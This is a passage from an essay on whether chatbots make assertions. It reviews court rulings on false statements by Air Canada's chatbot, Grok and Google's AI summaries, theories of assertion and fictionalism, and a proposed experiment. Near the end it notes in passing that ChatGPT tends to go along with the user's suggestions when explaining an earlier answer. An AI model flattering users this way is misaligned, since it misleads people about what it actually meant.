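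The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada sounds like the text reading, but Rivers was deciding who should pay, and a company is also responsible for what its human staff tell customers. The ruling also fits a third possibility, that customers take the chatbot's statements as claims by the airline. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list for lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

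The decisions in *Moffatt* and *Walters* are consistent with a single view of what chatbots are, because the users' situations differed. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about that airline's fares and had no particular reason to doubt the answer. In *Walters*, Riehl asked about a document he already had and got an answer he knew was wrong.

### German rulings against xAI and Google

In September 2025 a court in Hamburg considered a false public statement by Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had posted from its own account on the social network X that the campaigning association Campact lived on taxpayers' money. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Campact doesn't even have tax privileges.

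The court's preliminary injunction, LG Hamburg (2025), bars xAI from spreading the statement through Grok's account, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. The court accepted jurisdiction because the post was in German, aimed at German users and concerned a German association. Riehl received his answer in a private conversation, after agreeing to OpenAI's terms. People who came across Grok's post, however, may never have used the chatbot, so a court can't say much about what they knew of its failings.

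A Munich court gave more detailed reasons in May 2026, in a case two publishers brought against Google. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI summary above the search results then began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and advised customers not to pay unjustified demands. Its sources included a law firm's warning about a different company.

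In LG München I (2026), the court held that the summary was Google's own statement. The software had reworded and reordered the material and connected the publishers with companies that none of the linked pages connected them with.

Google argued that sensible users can see from the links that a summary rests on other people's pages, and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that whoever makes a statement isn't normally excused just because readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already protect people from false front-page headlines, even if the article inside corrects the error. The judges thought the same should apply to a summary that makes sense by itself and contains no hint that it may be unreliable. They wrote that users generally have no reason to check such a summary, and that it would be much less useful if they had to.

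Part of the summary counted as opinion, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. But the judges gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it didn't express anyone's conviction. So they treated the statement as something like an assertion by Google, but not a sincere one.

This ruling is also preliminary. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting it.

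### What a reasonable reader can't show

The rulings gave different weight to what actual readers believed.

| Case | Who received the statement | Did their actual belief matter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | A journalist who knew the facts | Yes, and he disbelieved it | OpenAI won |
| *Moffatt* | A customer who didn't know them | Yes, and the customer relied on it | Air Canada paid damages |
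| Campact against xAI | Readers of Grok's posts on X | No | Preliminary ban on the statement |
| The publishers against Google | People searching for the shop | No | Preliminary ban on most of the statements |

German courts judge a statement by how an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand it, so the Munich judges didn't need to find anyone who had believed the summary. The reasonable reader is a legal standard, and none of these rulings seems to rest on a survey of actual readers. When the Munich judges wrote that users have no reason to check, they meant that failing to check is excusable, which would be true even if most users did check.

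Judges may also choose a legal standard because of its likely effects. AEI welcomes the Georgia ruling because it encourages AI companies to warn their users and encourages journalists to verify chatbot output. These are reasons to want people to read sceptically, but they don't show that people do. Cason expected a reasonable user to heed the warnings, but a disclaimer in the German sunscreen experiment had no significant effect on how credible people found a chatbot's information.

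The testimony is better evidence than the standard, but it comes from very few people. Riehl's account is fairly credible because it hurt his friend's case, although a journalist might also be reluctant to admit that a chatbot had fooled him. He was also an unusual reader, because he was on the board of the organisation that filed the lawsuit he asked ChatGPT about.

The outcomes of these cases also don't show whom readers regard as the speaker. The plaintiffs sued companies because a chatbot has no money and can't obey an injunction. A company may be liable because it made a claim through its chatbot, because the chatbot made a claim on its behalf, or because it supplied a faulty product. Air Canada would have owed Moffatt the same amount on any of these grounds.

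### Lawsuits against Google and Meta

American courts are now considering AI statements that reached readers less well informed than Riehl. James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his allegation that Google's AI summaries said he was serving a life sentence without parole "according to Wikipedia". Keene says the Wikipedia article did not say this. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026, and the next month Keene filed an amended complaint alleging that the false statements had continued.

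Because the summary referred to Wikipedia, some readers may have thought that the claim was Wikipedia's and that Google was only passing it on. People similarly place part of the blame on a news outlet when an AI summary misreports it. If the case reaches trial, the lawyers may question people who saw the summaries, and their testimony would be more informative than another judge's view of the reasonable reader.

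Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 over false statements by its chatbot. They settled that August, before any court had ruled on how readers would take the statements. He also sued Google, and in July 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

American public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This is hard to prove when software generates the statement in seconds and no employee sees it. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses an unusual way around this problem in Starbuck's case against Google, whose chatbot allegedly produced statements implicating the company.

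A court would have to treat the chatbot as a reliable source about Google to use such output as proof of what the company knew. But the chatbot might admit wrongdoing if asked a leading question, as readily as the one that told a WildChat user it had made fake websites.

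## Whether evidence about users can settle if chatbots assert

Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake whether or not the chatbot had asserted anything. Philosophers disagree about whether users' behaviour helps show if a chatbot has made an assertion. Evidence about users could settle the question only if assertion, like money, depends on what people accept. If everyone in a country accepts shells as payment, the shells are money, and the whole country can't be mistaken about that. But many facts don't depend on what people accept, which is why people were wrong when they believed that whales were fish.

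According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theories of assertion are normative, treating certain norms as essential to the practice, while others are descriptive. Normative theories tend to make assertion more like money, which depends on how people treat it. There are at least four ways to argue from users' behavior to a conclusion about whether chatbots assert, and each needs different evidence.

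### Does treating a chatbot as a speaker make it one?

The most direct argument starts from the idea that assertion is a social practice:

1. Something makes assertions if a community treats it as committed to what it says.
2. Users treat chatbots as committed to what they say.
3. Therefore, chatbots make assertions.

The first premise resembles Brandom's view. In a passage that Schlangen (2025) quotes in slides for a talk, Brandom describes the commitment behind an assertion as a social status that people create by treating each other as committed. If being treated as committed is enough, a chatbot could assert things without having a mind, much as a company can.

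The second premise has less support. Some users correct and reproach chatbots, but most say nothing when an answer fails, and people asked about responsibility mostly don't assign it to the chatbot. The strict verdicts in the Gate 42 study may reflect the standard people apply to instruments. A practice also has to be fairly general, in the same way that buttons would become money only if many shopkeepers accepted them.

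Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that users can hardly avoid treating chatbots as committed to what they say. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe that friend in particular a true statement and a good reason for making it. When a chatbot gives a user the wrong time for a film, she looks for someone who owed her those things. The chatbot doesn't seem capable of owing anything, and nobody else told her the time. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". He thinks we can either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden our idea of responsibility to cover them, and he prefers the second.

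His main evidence is that we have only words like "assert", "promise" and "request" to describe these exchanges. He illustrates this with invented conversations with Alexa. But people also say that a clock tells the time, so the lack of a better word shows little about how they treat what they describe. And if we have to broaden our idea of responsibility to cover chatbots, presumably we don't yet hold them responsible in the way the second premise requires.

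### Do complaints count as sanctions?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also regard assertion as a social practice with norms, but they don't think that being treated as a speaker is enough. The first of their two requirements is that a system's outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that their purpose is to convey how things are. A language model trained only to predict text doesn't meet this requirement, because its outputs only need to be probable, but one trained further to give correct answers may meet it.

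The second requirement is that the people who deal with the system can sanction it. Williams and Bayne set out the three conditions for this and give Butlin and Viebahn's example of a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself.

| Condition | Human clerk | The thermometer | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep track of its credibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
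| It is sensitive to their doing so | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if people's ratings shaped its training |
| Losing credibility is bad for it | Yes | No | Probably not |

The thermometer meets the first two conditions, yet hardly anyone would say it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that a speaker must have something to lose to make assertions. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think current chatbots meet either requirement.

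On this account, user complaints aren't sanctions. The laptop owner who told a chatbot that a robot should have made life easier was reproaching it, but the chatbot was no worse off. If its maker uses such complaints in training, they may make later answers more accurate, just as the thermometer's button makes later readings more accurate. Users who cancel their subscriptions are sanctioning the company rather than the chatbot.

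Schlangen requires less. He writes that something isn't a commitment if breaking it can't have consequences, but he counts mild annoyance as a consequence. Users do get annoyed with chatbots, but a hearer's annoyance harms a speaker only if the speaker minds it or suffers for it later. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly argues that people who assert something in public should stake some of their reputation on it. ChatGPT has a reputation because people remember how often it is wrong, but it is doubtful whether ChatGPT has any stake in that reputation.

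The requirement that a speaker have something to lose is open to question. Suppose a dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him tells a nurse where to find his will. He has made an assertion, although losing credibility can no longer hurt him. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that they require only that a speaker be the kind of being others can sanction, and he still is. But they would then need to explain why this should decide whether he has made an assertion, when it makes no difference to what he tells the nurse.

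If Butlin and Viebahn are right, evidence about users can show that people keep track of a chatbot's credibility, but not that the chatbot has anything at stake, because even many complaints would not give it an interest in avoiding them.

### When assertion depends on the speaker's attitudes

Other philosophers think that assertion depends on what the speaker believes, intends or cares about. On their view, evidence about users is beside the point:

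1. A speaker can assert something only if it has certain attitudes, such as beliefs, intentions or respect for the hearer.
2. Users can't give a chatbot these attitudes by treating it as a speaker.
3. Therefore, evidence about users can't show that chatbots make assertions, and users who think they do may simply be mistaken.

The second premise is hard to deny, so the argument depends on the first. Almotahari thinks that appealing to beliefs and intentions isn't enough. An opponent could grant that chatbots have neither, call their statements "quasi-assertions", and insist that people learn from them in just the way they learn from assertions. The critics would then have won only an argument about a word. Almotahari looks for a difference in how the knowledge is passed on, and finds it in what he calls discursive respect. A speaker has this respect if she takes proper account of what her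 hearer wants from the conversation and acts accordingly. His argument can be put in five steps:

1. If someone in a joint project has respect for you, you owe them respect in return. Otherwise you are "mooching".
2. We don't owe present-day language models this kind of respect.
3. So they don't have discursive respect for us, and can't be cooperative speakers.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as a cooperative speaker does.
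5. So present-day language models can't assert.

Almotahari requires only that a speaker be able to cooperate. Liars, who make assertions without respecting their hearers, are therefore not a counterexample, since they have this ability and choose not to use it. Almotahari deliberately starts from the best cases of assertion, as a chemist who wants to understand gold starts with pure samples.

The second step is easier to dispute. It seems obvious that we owe a chatbot no respect, mainly because most of us already assume it doesn't care what we want to know. Someone who thought it did care might well feel she owed it some courtesy. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept most of its conclusion. Evidence about users can't settle whether we owe chatbots respect. Neuroscience News quotes Roberts as saying that people don't tend to treat talkative AI with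 full moral regard, but people have often failed to respect those who deserved it.

Almotahari also grants that his use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology and others might apply the word to a wider range of statements. A user who says ChatGPT claimed the museum was free may be using "claimed" in this wider sense. If so, she isn't mistaken even if his argument succeeds.

Research on the models themselves is better evidence of whether chatbots have anything like beliefs than users' opinions are. In a study described by Williams and Bayne, Marks and Tegmark found that patterns of activity inside two LLaMA-family models tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne think such models probably have states at least somewhat like beliefs, though they note that other researchers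 urge caution.

### What the ordinary word "claim" covers

Even if users can't turn a chatbot into a speaker, they may be good evidence of what "claim" means, since the meaning of an everyday word depends on how people use it:

1. How people apply a word when they know the relevant facts is evidence of what it means.
2. People who know how chatbots work still say that chatbots make claims.
3. Therefore, chatbots probably make claims in the ordinary sense of the word.

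Experimental philosophers often argue this way, using surveys and experiments to study everyday concepts such as knowledge and lying, as Kneer did with his hotel robot. The condition about knowing the facts matters because it excludes the Character.AI users who suspected that humans were typing the replies. Kneer's results can't show whether a liar needs beliefs, because the robot in his story had beliefs.

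Nobody seems to have tested the second premise directly. Researchers could tell participants to assume that a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions, check that they have understood, and then ask whether the chatbot claimed that the museum was free. If most said yes for the chatbot but no for a printed sign with the same words, that would be good evidence that the everyday concept of a claim doesn't require a mind.

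The questions would need careful wording, because people can think a sentence is meaningful and false without thinking that anyone has claimed it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings even if the chatbot has no intentions. They quote the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who wrote that GPT-5 found him almost a dozen holiday camps for his children, "all of them real". Klein clearly took the names to refer to actual camps and the information to be true. His use of "found" is weak evidence that he took GPT-5 to be claiming anything, since people also say that a medical test found something. A participant who agrees that a chatbot "said something false" may mean only that the sentence is false. It would be better to ask whether the chatbot claimed that the museum was free or only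 produced a sentence with that meaning.

Even with a clear result, philosophers could still use "assertion" more narrowly. Biologists stopped calling whales fish because a narrower category was more useful. Almotahari could similarly defend his definition by arguing that it picks out an especially important way of passing on knowledge.

### Can evidence about users refute fictionalism?

One of Mallory's two conditions on a theory of chatbot speech is that it should fit how people actually use chatbots, so evidence about users can count directly against his own theory:

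1. According to fictionalism, users normally take chatbot statements as claims only within make-believe.
2. People who are only making believe don't seriously insist that what they imagine is true.
3. Therefore, if users normally do insist that a chatbot really claimed something, fictionalism is false.

This applies only to descriptive fictionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hermeneutic. Someone who holds only that people ought to pretend could take the same results as proof that users need to change.

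Refuting fictionalism wouldn't show that chatbots assert, because users might treat chatbots' answers as readouts, or might mistake them for assertions. Confirming fictionalism wouldn't rule out that chatbots assert, either. If a stagehand runs on during a play and shouts that the theatre is on fire, he has asserted it even if the audience takes it as part of the show.

Stone and Stojnić's paper weakens the case for fictionalism even without data about users, because Mallory's argument starts from the premise that chatbot output is literally meaningless. If the sentences have their ordinary meanings whatever produced them, a user can understand "The museum is free on Sundays" without pretending anything.

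Most users would probably deny that they are pretending, but this doesn't refute fictionalism if, as Magnus and colleagues hold, people can make believe without being aware of it. However, a theory that allows unconscious pretense may be hard to test. Stanley raises a similar worry in *Hermeneutic Fictionalism* about philosophers who explain talk of things that don't exist, such as Zeus, as pretense. Because the rules that connect a game of make-believe with the real world don't have to be systematic, Stanley sees nothing to stop a philosopher from calling any troublesome way of talking a pretense.

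Researchers can still challenge users to see whether they recognise the fiction. It counts against the theory if users don't, but it proves little if they do. A museum visitor who mistakes a wax figure for a guard and asks it for directions will also admit that it isn't a guard once someone points this out, even though he wasn't pretending when he asked. Magnus and colleagues themselves say of chatbot apologies that people's considered opinions don't determine how they experience the words during a conversation.

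Researchers therefore also need evidence from before the challenge. Peters suggests looking at whether a person uses an idea as a premise in her reasoning, and how firmly she holds it when she meets evidence against it. The relevant idea here is that the chatbot vouched for its answer, not that the museum is free, because someone who makes believe in order to learn facts will also believe that the museum is free.

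Whether users want apologies from chatbots could also be revealing. Magnus and colleagues argue that a user learns nothing about the rest of the world by pretending that a chatbot has really apologised. An apology is therefore no use to someone who goes along with the fiction just to find out when a museum is free. If she wants one anyway, a fictionalist has to explain why.

### Proto-assertion and AI testimony

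Some philosophers respond to the conflicting considerations by looking for something between assertion and mere output. Williams and Bayne start with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She seems to be doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, but she may not fully understand her words, grasp what her listener knows, or care about her reputation for accuracy. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter, much as a child taking a few hesitant steps is on her way to being a walker.

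They think that current chatbots are also proto-asserters, with a different mix of abilities. Chatbots can defend a statement, explain it, take it back and switch between stating facts and telling stories, but their grasp of other people's minds is patchy. On this view, the self-adjusting thermometer doesn't qualify because it can do almost none of these things. Critics such as Green and Michel object that one can't partly assert something, just as one can't partly bet. But the toddler example is a good reason to think that abilities which develop gradually have borderline cases.

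The mixed evidence about users doesn't support proto-assertion, even though it would fit well with it. A split jury doesn't show that the defendant half committed the crime. Users may likewise disagree about chatbots because some users are wrong. Mixed treatment would amount to a mixed status only if treatment creates the status, as in the argument from social practice.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, gives users a more definite role. He argues that the usual concept of testimony applies only to humans, because it requires intentions, responsibility and a capacity to be trusted. His separate concept of AI testimony has three conditions:

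- The output states something, or lets the hearer infer a statement from it.
- An AI system generated it, and no human was directly involved in delivering it.
- The hearer experiences it much as she would experience the same testimony from a person.

A recorded railway announcement fails the second condition, and so does a text message from your brother that your phone reads aloud. The third condition is a matter of degree, and a humanlike robot meets it better than a chat window does. Researchers could test the third condition by studying users, and in that sense evidence about users could settle whether AI testimony occurs. But Freiman deliberately leaves out what makes a human speaker answerable, and he passes questions of responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system. A user could find a chatbot's voice perfectly human and still think that nobody has claimed anything,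 so AI testimony can occur without the claim reading.

### When users take the same answer differently

Suppose two friends ask ChatGPT about the museum and get the same sentence, which one takes as a claim and the other as a readout. If a colleague had said it and they disagreed about whether he was joking, they could ask him what he meant. Asking ChatGPT is less useful, because when it explains an earlier answer, it tends to go along with what the user suggests.

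If assertion depends on the speaker's attitudes, at least one of the friends is wrong, and no survey can show which. If it depends on social practice, neither friend's opinion settles whether the chatbot asserted something. Someone who raises a hand at an auction may have made a bid even if the person in the next seat thinks he was waving, because the rules of the auction determine what counts as a bid. Such rules may not exist yet for chatbots. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked about responsibility, some participants held the program responsible and others the people behind it. When people are this divided, there may be no fact yet about whether a chatbot's statement counts as an assertion.

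For Freiman, the same sentence can be AI testimony to one friend and not to the other, depending on how each experiences it. This is harmless, though it sounds odd, because a remark can also be news to one person and not to another. Fictionalism can likewise be true of some users and false of others. Mallory says that delusion isn't the norm, so he can accept that some users are deluded, but he needs most of the others to be making believe.

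### An experiment with four sources

To find out how a particular person takes a chatbot's answer, researchers could compare her reactions to it with her reactions to things they understand better. In this experiment, each participant would plan four day trips on a small budget and keep whatever she didn't spend. For each trip she would get her information from a different source, in random order:

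- an ordinary chatbot
- a human adviser who answers by text message
- an electronic display of visitor information
- a ghost in a simple text game, whose lines the researchers wrote in advance

All four sources would rely on the same visitor leaflets, which participants would know are right about 95% of the time, so differences in expected accuracy should matter less. On each trip, one answer, such as "The museum is free on Sundays", would be false because of a misprint and would cost the participant £2. The researchers would then show her the correct price and tell her they had fixed the leaflet, so she would need nothing more from the source.

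A week before the trips, participants would say whether each kind of source can literally claim that something is so. After each false answer, they would say whether the source itself should still take it back. They could also spend 10p to ask it to do so, knowing that the reply would contain no new information and that later answers wouldn't change. At the end, the researchers would ask those who wanted an answer taken back whether they meant this literally, were speaking as if the source had made a claim, or only wanted the information corrected.

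The table shows how a participant should treat the chatbot on each reading.

| | Claim reading | Text reading | Pretense reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week earlier, can a chatbot literally claim something? | Yes | No | No |
| Should it take the false answer back? | Yes, like the adviser | No, like the display | Yes, like the ghost |
| Does she pay for the request? | As readily as for the adviser | As rarely as for the display | As readily as for the ghost |
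| What does she say when challenged? | She meant it literally | She made no demand to explain | She was speaking as if |

A user who is only pretending that a chatbot makes claims would be expected to deny at first that chatbots make claims, then demand that the chatbot take back its answer, and finally explain that she didn't mean the demand literally. If she said a week earlier that chatbots do make claims, and backs down when challenged, she has more likely changed her mind, like the visitor who spoke to the wax figure.

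A habit of talking to machines as if they were people could produce the same pattern as pretense. Having to pay 10p should make some participants stop and think, but it wouldn't rule habit out. If hardly anyone pays even for the human adviser, the researchers will learn nothing from the payments and will have only what participants say, so they should try out different amounts first.

If most participants treated the chatbot like the adviser, that would support the claim that users treat chatbots as committed to what they say, but Butlin and Viebahn could still question whether the chatbot has anything to lose.

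The hardest case is a user who pretends only as much as she must to learn the price. She would demand nothing from the chatbot and pay nothing, so she would look just like someone who treats it as a display. Mallory might say that she is still pretending, as he says of people who use calculators. But then he would have to say the same of participants who read the display, and no result of this experiment could count against his view.
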